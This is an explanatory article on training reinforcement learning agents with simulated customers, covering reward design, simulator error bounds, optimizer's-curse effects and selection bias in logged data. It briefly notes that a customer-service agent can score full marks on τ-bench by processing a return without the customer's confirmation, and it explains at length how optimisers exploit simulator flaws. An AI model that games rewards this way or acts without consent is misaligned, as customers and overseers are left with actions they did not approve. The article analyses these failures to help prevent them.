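# Training Agents on Synthetic Customers: Reward Design, Overfitting to the Simulator, and Transfer to Real People

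## What does it mean to train an agent on synthetic customers?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Companies apply it to decisions they make repeatedly about the same people, such as which offer to send, which products to put at the top of a page, how much to bid for an advertisement, and what to tell someone who wants a refund. Trial and error on real customers is slow and costs money, so much of this training happens on synthetic customers. A program called a simulator generates these customers, their reactions to the agent, and often the reward.

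A shop might decide each week which discount to email each customer. In *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025) worked with a similar business, a large American home-decor retailer that every day emails more than 20 million people a coupon for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 percent off.

### The shop's problem in symbols

The standard framework is the Markov decision process. The *state* is everything about a customer that affects what happens next, such as how often she buys, when she last ordered, and which coupons she has had lately. The agent usually observes only part of the state. For example, the shop has her order history but doesn't know how much rent she pays. An *action* is one of the discounts. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Giving everyone ten percent off is a policy, though in practice the rule is usually a neural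 network.

After the coupon goes out, the customer buys or doesn't, and she enters the next week in a slightly different state. The *transition* function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for that week, such as the amount the customer spent after the discount. The *reward function* is the formula or judge that produces this number.

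Because of transitions, the shop can't treat each week as a separate problem. Baek and colleagues found that customers who had recently received many strong discounts responded less to the next one. In their theoretical model, a customer remembers the best coupon of the past few days, and the better it was, the less likely she is to buy at whatever the shop offers today. With five coupon values and a three-day memory, the state is the list of the last three coupons, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 states. Under the best policies in this model, the shop repeats a cycle in which it offers poor coupons long enough for the customer to forget the good one, then offers a good one once. One such cycle is 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 12, 20 percent, so the best coupon appears once a week.

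To compare policies the agent needs a single number for each. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, give the usual one, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward in week t, and γ is the *discount factor*, which makes later rewards count for less and is unrelated to the shop's discounts. The sum inside the brackets is the *return*. J(π) is the *expected return*, the average over all random outcomes, such as which customers the shop has and how each of them reacts. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest J.

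An invented example shows how γ affects the agent's choice. A customer's usual basket costs $50. With a coupon for 20 percent off, she buys with probability 0.5, which is worth $20 on average, but next week at full price she waits for another coupon and buys with probability 0.1, worth $5. Without a coupon, she buys with probability 0.3 in both weeks, worth $15 each time. With γ = 0, the agent counts only this week's revenue, $20 against $15, and sends the coupon. With γ = 0.9, sending the coupon is worth 20 + 0.9 × 5 = $24.50 and withholding it is worth 15 + 0.9 × 15 = $28.50, so the agent withholds it.

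An algorithm can increase revenue without looking ahead, though. The one the home-decor retailer deployed maximised expected revenue for the next day only, which amounts to γ = 0. In an A/B test (a live experiment that randomly assigns customers to one of two policies), it brought in 4.5 percent more revenue per user than the retailer's old method.

### Three kinds of simulator

A simulator takes the place of the real shop, so it has to supply customers in some starting state, their transitions between states, and usually the rewards. Simulators differ mainly in where the customers' behaviour comes from.

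In a hand-specified simulator, it comes from a programmer. RecSim NG, a Google toolkit for simulating recommender systems, is a good specimen because the rules fit in a few lines. In an example from Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, each user has an interest vector S, a list of numbers that the program draws at random. Each item has a vector F_i of the same length and a quality q_i between −1 and 1. The user sees a short list of items and picks item i with probability proportional to exp(−‖F_i − S‖), so items close to her interests win more often. Afterwards her interests move:

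$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \lambda q_i (F_i - S_{t-1}) + \xi,$$

where λ is her sensitivity and ξ is random noise. A good item pulls her interests towards it and a bad one pushes them away.

Mladenov and colleagues then trained a recommender on users of roughly this sort. It saw only the last 15 items the user had consumed, not S. Each round of training ran 1,000 simulated users for 100 steps, added up their engagement, and adjusted the network to make recommendations that had preceded high engagement more likely. Some topics had better items on average, so the recommender faced a trade-off much like the shop's. It could please the user now, or accept lower engagement for a while to steer her towards topics that would hold her longer. Simulated engagement rose over the rounds. The toolkit's designers regard it mainly as a way to study and compare algorithms under controlled conditions, and treat transfer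 to live systems as a secondary use. That seems wise, since *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) criticizes RecSim NG and similar toolkits for using overly simplistic user models.

*RetailSynth* (Xia, Arian and colleagues, 2023) simulates shoppers by splitting each shopping trip into four decisions: whether to visit, which categories to buy from, which product to choose, and how many to buy. The researchers chose the equations by hand and then tuned the parameters to public grocery data, so the simulator falls between a hand-specified one and one learned from data.

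A simulator fitted to logged data learns its customers' behaviour from the company's own records of what it did and how people responded. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built one at ByteDance. The setting is an app that promises users a small bonus for watching an advertisement, before the app knows what the advertisement will earn. The team fitted neural networks to past offers, to predict whether an offer leads to a showing, whether the user watches to the end, what the advertiser pays, and how the user's recent-behaviour features change. The reward for one offer is

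$$r = I - \lambda\, y\, a,$$

where I is the advertising revenue, a is the promised bonus, y is 1 if the user finishes watching and 0 if not, and λ (not the sensitivity in RecSim NG) sets how heavily the cost counts. One episode, meaning one run of the decision process from start to finish, has at most 6 to 20 offers and lasts about an hour. The agent practises on short imagined continuations of situations from the logs, mixed with the logged events themselves.

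Other simulators of this kind cover shopping and video feeds. *Simulating User Feedback for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendations* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2019) trained one network to generate e-commerce histories and another to tell them from real ones. Virtual Taobao, which simulates shoppers on Alibaba's marketplace, takes a similar approach. KuaiSim, built from logs of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, simulates clicks, likes, comments and other reactions, as well as when the user leaves. It is still in use, for example in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026).

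Neither approach helps much when the agent has to hold a conversation. For that, researchers use a role-playing simulator, which is a general language model prompted to act as a customer. Many have copied the design of *τ-bench*, a test for customer-service agents that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at the AI company Sierra. It has a retail domain with 115 tasks and an airline domain with 50. Each domain has a database (in retail, 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders), tools the agent can use to look up or change data, and a rulebook. Yao and colleagues call the rulebook a "policy", but it is unrelated to the policy π.

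The customer is GPT-4 with an instruction that the agent never sees. One of them makes it play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can only do one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The agent talks to her, calls tools and consults the rulebook until she ends the conversation. Then a program computes

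$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

r_action is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome exactly, which for Mei Davis means that the return of the bottle is the only change. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. There is no partial credit. The database responds to a tool call in the same way every time, but the customer's replies are random samples from the language model, and this matters a good deal. In the original experiments GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, while its chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight averaged only about 25 percent.

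In τ-bench the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has 30 tools for operating a mock phone. The agent may have to ask her to check the status bar or turn off airplane mode, and the reward depends on whether the phone works at the end. The phone's condition limits what she can report, which seems to reduce the simulated customer's errors. The researchers found such errors in 16 percent of telecom conversations, compared with 40 percent in retail. These errors are separate from the differences that researchers have measured between simulated and real users. Newer benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) also pair a simulated customer with a tool-using agent.

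All of these started as tests, but a test that returns a reward has most of what a training environment needs. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while they talk with a user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing set of language models that stand in for environments and users during training. The extreme case in the survey is Simia, in which one language model plays the user, the agent and the environment, and has produced over 90,000 artificial steps from a handful of real examples.

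### Why companies simulate

The most obvious reason to train on synthetic customers is cost. An agent's actions are close to random early in training. Zhao and colleagues point out that in the bonus-for-advertisements setting, every experiment on real users spends money on incentives, and a half-trained policy can both lose revenue and give users an erratic experience.

Customers buy so rarely that collecting training data from real ones takes a long time. In *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions*, Xia, Narayanamoorthy and colleagues (2024) used the RetailSynth simulator to train coupon agents on data from 100,000 synthetic shoppers, who received coupons from a random policy over 50 time steps. The data covered five million coupon decisions and roughly a year of purchasing. A real shop would have to hand out coupons at random for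 that whole year before it could train on the results. All the experiments in the paper together took about 1,950 hours of processor time.

Customers may also be harmed if they get worse recommendations, pay more than their neighbours, or have a refund sent to the wrong card. The RetailSynth paper cites fairness, along with business constraints, as a reason retailers can't experiment aggressively with prices.

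Live experiments are still possible. The home-decor retailer fitted a model to old records, went straight to an A/B test, and kept a small group of customers on random coupons to collect clean data. But its agent had only five actions and looked only one day ahead. An agent that must learn long sequences of decisions needs far more trial and error than most companies will allow on paying customers.

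### Where a simulator can be wrong

A simulator can be wrong about who the customers are, about how they react, and about what it scores.

Choosing which customers to simulate is a choice about starting states, and one easy mistake is to have them all write in English. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which GPT-5's tool-calling error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 percent when requests came in Chinese instead of English, often because the model copied Chinese words into fields that expected English. τ-bench has a subtler bias. Each of its instructions was refined until only one outcome was possible, so its design excludes customers who don't know what they want.

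A customer's reaction includes both the immediate response and the change of state that follows. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, all KuaiSim users clicked at similar rates, though their likes did depend on their tastes. An agent trained on those clicks gains little by personalising. Simulating the right population does not ensure realistic reactions, and *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) lists matching real distributions and matching causal responses as separate criteria for user simulators. For example, a simulated shop can sell as much milk as the real one and still be wrong about how a coupon affects milk sales.

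A simulator can reward the wrong behaviour even when its customers are perfectly realistic. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can earn r = 1 on τ-bench after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the rulebook. In RetailSynth, the coupon agents maximised revenue, with profit margin and customer retention as secondary measures. Revenue is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the shop's actual goal. The choice of proxy matters because revenue and retention can conflict. When every customer got the same coupon, raising the discount from zero towards 40 percent kept more customers but brought in less revenue.

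The combined effect of these errors on a given policy is the *sim-to-real gap*. Da and colleagues define it as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

where ψ is any measure of performance, taken in the same way in the simulator (s) and in reality (r). The gap belongs to a policy as much as to a simulator. The same simulator may predict the results of "ten percent for everybody" almost perfectly, because the logs are full of ten-percent coupons, and be wildly off for a policy that sends 40.

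There is one more source of disappointment, and people easily confuse it with a bad simulator. Training never sees the simulator's true average J_s(π). It sees an average over the n synthetic customers that the simulator happened to produce, which we can write Ĵ_n(π). The distance between that and the real result J_r(π) splits in two:

$$\hat{J}_n(\pi) - J_r(\pi) = \big[\hat{J}_n(\pi) - J_s(\pi)\big] + \big[J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)\big].$$

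The first bracket is sampling error. Suppose that among 200 synthetic customers, the ones who joined in March happen to buy a lot whenever they get 20 percent off. A flexible enough policy will learn to favour people who joined in March. This is overfitting to a finite set of customers, and training on 200,000 of them instead would remove the coincidence. The second bracket is the sim-to-real gap, measured in expected return. Suppose the simulated customers have no memory of past coupons. Then 20 percent off works as well in week 30 as in week 1, so the agent learns to send it every week, and real customers learn to expect it. Adding another ten million synthetic customers would not help, because they would not remember past coupons either.

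In both failures, the policy improves in training but the real shop sees no benefit. Testing the policy on new customers from the same simulator can distinguish the two. If it does worse on these than on the customers it trained on, the problem is at least partly sampling error. A policy that exploits a wrong rule of behaviour in the simulator will pass this test easily.

When Xia and colleagues cut the number of training customers in RetailSynth's coupon experiments from 100,000 to 10,000, revenue fell by about 1 percent for two simple linear methods and by about 7 percent for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network. The simulated shoppers followed the same rules in training and evaluation, so the losses came from the smaller sample. Checking whether real shoppers follow those rules would not have revealed these losses.

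## Why does training in a simulator find the simulator's errors?

A company can generate as many synthetic customers as it likes, so it can make sampling error very small. What remains is the sim-to-real gap in expected return. If we write e(π) for this gap, then for every policy π

$$J_s(\pi) = J_r(\pi) + e(\pi),$$

where J_s is the return with simulated customers and J_r the return with real ones. Training searches for the policy with the highest J_s. A dollar that comes from serving customers well and a dollar that comes from a mistake about customers raise J_s by the same amount. So a policy can win because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or through some mixture of the two. If the candidates are about equally good, the error decides.

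### Ten discount policies

Suppose a shop uses a simulator to compare ten discount policies, each truly worth $10 per customer. The simulator's estimate for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $2. For any policy chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average. But the shop picks the policy with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears to be worth 10 + 2 × 1.54, or about $13.1, on average. With real customers it earns $10, the same as any of the other policies.

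With a hundred such policies, the winner appears to be worth about $15.0, and with a million, about $19.7, but the real gain is still zero in both cases.

This is a case of a general inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} J_s(\pi)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[J_s(\pi)\big].$$

The expectation is an average over the simulators the shop might have built, for example from another year's records. In each of them, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the policy that is best in reality, so the average highest score is at least as high as that policy's average score. If the errors average zero for each policy, the best policy's average score equals what it really earns, so the winning score is on average at least that high. The two averages are equal only if the same policy scores highest in every simulator.

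Real simulators often have errors that don't average to zero. For example, the simulated customers with no memory of past coupons make frequent deep discounts look too good in every version. The selection argument still applies, because a consistent error in favour of deep discounts is even easier for training to find than a random one.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest case, three alternatives are all truly worth zero, and the estimates are unbiased with errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the client should expect to be disappointed by that much. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2020) also starts from unbiased estimates, for which the expected regret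 is zero if somebody fixes the choice beforehand.

Roboticists have a version for training in simulation. An engineer who doesn't know a robot's exact mass or friction can draw n sets of plausible values, build a simulator from each, and train one policy on all of them. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimisation bias as

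$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \hat{J}_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_{\pi} J(\pi) \;\ge\; 0,$$

where Ĵ_n is here the average return over the n simulators and J the average over all the simulators the engineer could have drawn. In their toy example, someone sits in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, doesn't know which, and has to set the spring so as to fly as low as possible. With 30 randomly drawn planets, the flight that the best simulated setting appeared to give was about 0.9 metres lower than the best setting can truly achieve on average.

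Adding simulators never increases the bias and normally reduces it. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of its n + 1 leave-one-out averages, each taken over n simulators. A single policy must now do well on all of these averages, whereas training on each set of n simulators separately could select a different best policy for each, so the expected maximum can't rise.

This result is encouraging, but Muratore and colleagues assume that the real robot is one draw from the same range of simulators. A thousand simulators with different price sensitivities won't help the shop if the simulated customers forget their coupons in all of them and real customers don't.

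### How wrong can a nearly right simulator be?

The standard deviation of 2 was invented. To get from the quality of a simulator to the size of e(π), researchers use the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out its assumptions. The simulator and the real environment have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state and under every policy, the simulator's expected reward is off by at most ε, and its probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ in *total variation*, which is the share of the probability that sits on the wrong states. Then for any policy, run unchanged in both,

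$$|J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

(Lobel and Parr use a distance that is twice the total variation, so their version has an extra factor of one half.)

If γ = 0.95 and both errors are 0.01, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, as if the agent collected the full reward for 20 steps. A reward error of 0.01 over those 20 steps adds up to 0.2. Transition errors matter much more, because a customer who ends up in the wrong state may never return to the right path. At each of about 20 steps, there is a 0.01 probability of a mistake that can change the return by up to 20, and 0.95 × 20 × 20 × 0.01 = 3.8. The estimate of a policy's return can therefore be off by up to 4.0, a fifth of the maximum, even when the simulator is 99 percent right at every step.

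This slightly overstates the danger. A simulated customer who has already gone wrong can't go wrong a second time from the right path, but the lemma counts her again at every step. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the simulated and real distributions of states still overlap. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)^t survives t steps. With δ = 0.01 that is 82 percent after 20 steps and 37 percent after 100. This gives the bound

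$$|J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

which is about 3.4 with the same numbers.

No smaller bound is possible under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that reaches it. In a shop version of their example, the simulator has a loyal customer who brings in a reward of 1 every week forever, for a return of 20. In reality she brings in 0.99 a week and has a one in a hundred chance each week of leaving for good, for a return of 16.6. A data scientist who checked this simulator one week at a time would probably find it accurate.

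The horizon matters a lot. The table keeps both errors at 0.01 and changes only the discount factor.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

At γ = 0.99 the lemma's bound is useless because no error could exceed 100 anyway, but the exact worst-case error is still half the maximum return. The home-decor retailer's algorithm used γ = 0, where errors don't compound.

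How fast errors compound also depends on the policy. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a related bound for environments without randomness. The reward error again gets multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The transition error gets multiplied by

$$\frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)},$$

where L_r, L_f and L_π say how strongly the reward, the next state and the policy's action respond to a small change in their inputs. The formula applies only while γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. If a simulated customer is slightly off, a responsive policy treats her differently from the real one, and this pushes the two further apart. For instance, with γ = 0.95, L_r = 1 and L_f = 0.8, the multiplier is about 79 for a policy that ignores the customer's state (L_π = 0) and about 259 for one with L_π = 0.2. So personalisation, which is usually the reason for training an agent at all,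 also makes the agent more sensitive to errors in the simulator.

Language models that simulate environments have the same problem. Li and colleagues report that some predict the next state of structured text games with about 99 percent accuracy. If mistakes were independent, a 50-step episode would still have about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one. The survey also cites a study in which language models identified the right next state more than 75 percent of the time but rarely scored above 65 percent when planning a whole procedure. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of compounding errors, but the two scores come from different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

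### Why training moves towards the worst case

A worst case would be tolerable if policies only ended up there by bad luck. But a policy chooses which situations it gets into, and training changes the policy. A version of the simulation lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) makes this explicit. It replaces the largest transition error with an average:

$$|J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_s^{\pi}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(s,a)\big].$$

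Here TV(s, a) is the total-variation error after action a in state s, and d_s^π is the distribution of states and actions that policy π visits in the simulator. Suppose the simulator is perfect in 99 percent of the situations that arise under the shop's current policy and completely wrong in the other 1 percent, so its average error is 0.01. Under a new policy that spends half its time in the bad situations, the same simulator has an average error of 0.5.

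Training steers the agent toward situations that the simulator's errors make look profitable, and away from those they make look unprofitable. The shop therefore encounters the first kind of error repeatedly, but never learns what opportunities it missed because of the second.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe this using a second agent, which acts in the real environment and is rewarded at each step by the simulator's error at that step, so it learns to find places where the simulator is wrong. They prove that, for every policy, the gap between simulated and real return is at most the highest total error this agent could collect, times γ and a constant for how sharply the value of a state changes between neighbouring states. An ordinary agent is rewarded with J_r + e, so it learns to exploit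 only the errors that raise its score, even if its real return falls, as long as the error more than makes up for the loss.

Standard methods for building a simulator do little to prevent this because they minimise the average prediction error over the recorded situations. A simulator can have a low average error and still get one transition wrong, and an agent can learn to repeat that transition. Dann and colleagues compared the standard method with one that actively collects data where the simulator is most wrong. On a simulated pendulum, their method raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the regions with the trickiest dynamics from 0.178 to 0.081.

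None of this requires random errors. Most reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps, each in a direction that raises J_s. The slope of J_s is the slope of J_r plus the slope of e. Early in training, J_r usually supplies most of the slope because the policy still has a lot of room for real improvement. At the policy that is best for real customers, J_r is flat, so any remaining slope in J_s comes entirely from e, and following it moves the policy past that point.

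In an invented example, a shop gives everyone a discount of d percent, and its real profit per customer is 10 + 0.2d − 0.01d² dollars. The last term is large because customers learn to wait for discounts. The simulator captures only part of this effect, so its coefficient on d² is 0.004 instead of 0.01.

| Discount (percent) | Simulated profit | Real profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
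| 5 | $10.90 | $10.75 |
| 10 | $11.60 | $11.00 |
| 15 | $12.10 | $10.75 |
| 20 | $12.40 | $10.00 |
| 25 | $12.50 | $8.75 |

Simulated and real profit both rise as the discount increases to 10 percent. After that, simulated profit keeps rising while real profit falls, until training settles on a 25 percent discount and the shop earns less than it would with no discount. If the team had run out of computing time at 12 percent, the shop would have earned $10.96 and the simulator would have seemed like a success.

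In robotics, Koos and colleagues hypothesised in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator reproduces badly, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021). *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) therefore proposes searching for solutions that score highly in simulation and are also simulated accurately, two goals that are likely to conflict. After the search, the engineer picks the highest-scoring solution whose estimated simulation accuracy is above some threshold. Adding a penalty for uncertainty to the reward rests on a similar idea.

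### Stronger optimisers and more actions

The discount table also shows why a better training algorithm can produce a worse policy. By definition, a stronger optimiser finds a higher J_s. The shop benefits while J_r rises with J_s, but once further gains in J_s lower J_r, the stronger optimiser can leave the shop with a worse policy than a weaker one would.

In the selection argument, the strength of the search corresponds to the number of policies it effectively compares. If the policies' errors are independent and normal, the winner's expected error grows roughly like the standard deviation times √(2 ln K) for K policies, so a hundredfold increase in search increases the error by much less than a hundredfold. But reinforcement learning searches through enormous numbers of policies. Baek and colleagues' model has 125 states and five coupon values, so there are 5^125, or about 10^87, ways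 to assign a coupon to every state. With ten coupon values and the same three-day memory, there would be 1,000 states and 10^1000 policies. These counts can't be used as K in the formula, because two policies that differ in a single state have nearly the same error. Nobody knows how many independent candidates 10^87 policies amount to, but the number increases with the number of actions.

New actions are also often ones the company has rarely tried, so the simulator is likely to be less accurate about them. The policy that scores highest tends to come from the group whose errors vary most. Suppose the shop has ten familiar policies, each truly worth $10 per customer, with simulator errors of standard deviation $0.50. It also considers a hundred unfamiliar ones, each truly worth $8, with errors of standard deviation $4. The best familiar policy will appear to be worth about $10.80 and the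 best unfamiliar one about $18. The shop will almost always choose an unfamiliar policy and earn $2 less per customer. Simulator errors made the search pointless in the original example, but here they make it harmful, because the policies with the largest errors are also worse.

### What happened in experiments

Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two real machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball in the middle, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each policy got 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole. The policies trained on a single simulator, built from the manufacturer's specifications, solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they succeeded in two trials with the ball and none with the pole.

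The result is striking because the manufacturer's figures were presumably not far off. But it doesn't prove that the policies had exploited the simulator's errors, since a policy can also fail because it is fragile and has never had to cope with a slightly different machine.

Dann and colleagues' experiment isolates the simulator's effect better. They used four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up first, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching a target with a jointed arm. A physics program stood in for reality. In the standard approach, an agent pursued reward in that program for a million steps, and a neural network learned from the resulting data to predict the next state and the reward. A new policy then trained from scratch in this learned simulator only. In three of the four tasks, it failed to achieve any meaningful performance when returned to the physics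 program. When the data came from an agent that sought out the simulator's errors, a policy trained in the same way came close to the optimum in all four tasks. The same algorithm trained the final policy in both cases, so the difference must come from the simulators, because of their data, the way they were fitted, or both.

Both experiments compare only end results, so they show that a policy can succeed in simulation and fail in reality, but not whether real return rises and then falls during training, as it does in the discount table. A small mistake also matters more when balancing a pole on a cart, because the pole falls within seconds, whereas a shop that sends a slightly wrong coupon still has the customer the next week.

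Dann and colleagues write that powerful optimisers "inevitably" exploit small inaccuracies, though in their own results the standard simulator was good enough for balancing the pole. Li and colleagues describe a recurring failure in which an agent reaches states that a language-model simulator can't simulate accurately, and the responses become increasingly unrealistic. But they also report that on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks, agents trained in an environment simulated by a language model did better than agents trained in the real one. The survey suggests that the simulated environment gave more consistent feedback and was easier to explore. Training in an imperfect simulator can evidently produce better agents than training in the real environment, at least when agents aren't rewarded for exploiting the simulator's errors.

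### When the ranking survives

The shop doesn't need accurate returns in order to choose well. It only needs the right policy to come out on top. Let π* be the best policy for real customers and π̂ the one that wins in the simulator. Since π̂ won, J_s(π̂) is at least J_s(π*), and rearranging gives

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; e(\hat{\pi}) - e(\pi^*).$$

The shop's loss is at most the difference between two errors. In the worst case, one error is as positive as the simulation lemma allows and the other is as negative, so Lobel and Parr put the possible loss at twice the bound. With the earlier numbers, that would be 8.0 out of 20, or 6.7 with their exact bound.

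But if the error is the same for every policy, the difference is zero and the shop loses nothing. If every simulated customer spends $3 more than a real one would, whatever the shop does, the revenue forecasts will be badly wrong but the policies will still be ranked correctly. An error that inflates every policy's return by ten percent also leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors about things that never affect the reward don't matter either. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background, which a simulator can safely leave out.

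Policies usually share part of their error. In the example with ten policies, suppose the errors still have standard deviation 2 but any two have a correlation of 0.9. Only the part that differs between policies can influence the choice, and its standard deviation is 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63. The winner then appears to be worth about $11.0 on average instead of $13.1. Highly correlated errors are probably normal when a shop compares minor variations on its current policy.

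The ranking can also stay reliable if the errors are small compared with the real differences between policies. Suppose the ten policies' true values also vary, with a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $2, independently of the errors. On average, the winner will appear to be worth about $14.4 but will actually be worth about $12.2. Half of the apparent gain over the mean is real, which many companies would accept. If the errors have a standard deviation of only $0.5, the winner will appear to be worth $13.2 and will actually be worth $13.0, close to the $13.1 average for the best of the ten policies.

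Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, show that the expected disappointment with their three alternatives shrinks as the true values move apart. When the values are equal, each alternative has the highest estimate a third of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.85. When the values are separated by one standard deviation of the error, the analyst picks the truly best alternative 73 percent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. The original paper had reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at one standard deviation because of an error in the simulation model.

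So a shop is likely to choose the right policy well before its simulator can forecast profit accurately. It may be right to use a policy it selected in a decent simulator, even if budgeting for the simulated profit would be a mistake.

A company can measure whether its simulator ranks policies correctly. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* describes a sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which compares how several policies perform in the simulator with how they perform in reality. A value near 1 predicts good transfer, while a value near 0 indicates that the agent has exploited the simulation. The measurement requires real trials, such as the live tests of ten bidding policies discussed later. The result also depends on which policies are compared. In the discount table, simulated and real profits rank discounts of 0, 5 and 10 percent in the same order, but rank 10, 15, 20 and 25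 percent in opposite orders. A company that checked its simulator only on the small discounts it already offers would therefore see a perfect ranking, even though training in that simulator would lead the agent to offer 25 percent.

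## Why do simulators built from customer records mispredict new offers?

A simulator fitted to logged data learns only from offers the company chose to make. The company usually had reasons for its choices but often didn't record them. A marketing manager may send discounts to customers who seem about to leave, and a delivery firm may pay couriers more on wet evenings. The people who got an offer then differ from those who didn't, which statisticians call *selection bias*. A factor that influences both the choice of offer and the outcome, such as a customer's loyalty, is a *confounder*. A model can predict such records accurately and still get the effect of a new offer wrong.

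### A coupon that seems to reduce sales

In an invented example, a shop has 1,000 loyal customers and 1,000 at risk of leaving, and it sends coupons mostly to those at risk.

| Customers | Got a coupon | Of these, bought | Got no coupon | Of these, bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 100 | 65 (65%) | 900 | 540 (60%) |
| At risk | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 245 (24.5%) | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |

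The coupon raises the chance of a purchase by 5 percentage points for loyal customers and 10 for those at risk, an average of 7.5. But if the shop never recorded who is loyal, the simulator can learn only from the bottom row, where coupons seem to cut the purchase rate from 55 to 24.5 percent.

Without coupons, only 15 percent of the customers who got one would have bought anything. The apparent effect, in percentage points, therefore splits into

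$$\underbrace{24.5 - 55}_{-30.5} \;=\; \underbrace{(24.5 - 15)}_{+9.5} \;+\; \underbrace{(15 - 55)}_{-40}.$$

The 9.5 is the coupon's effect on the people who received it. The −40 is selection bias, the difference that would have existed between the two groups without the coupon.

Ordinary checks wouldn't reveal the problem. On new customers under the old policy, the simulator would predict 795 purchases per 2,000 customers, which is right. Its predictions fail only when the policy changes:

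| Policy | Simulated purchases | Real purchases |
|---|---|---|
| No coupons | 1,100 | 700 |
| Old policy | 795 | 795 |
| Coupons for everyone | 490 | 850 |

An agent rewarded for purchases would learn to withhold all coupons, and the shop would lose 95 purchases compared with its old policy. The simulator ranks the three policies in the reverse of their true order. Records of two million more customers would make the −30.5 estimate more precise but would not correct it.

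The delivery company DoorDash has written that its earlier estimates of the effect of extra peak-time pay were "inherently biased" because it had not used a causal method to derive them.

### Wrong after a single step

Selection can mislead a model even when the company records everything relevant. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) illustrates this with a ball that a controller tries to keep at a height of 62.5. A push of strength *a* moves the ball from height *y* to *y* + *a*, plus some noise. The controller sets *a* = (62.5 − *y*)/15, with small random deviations, so it pushes harder when the ball is further from the target.

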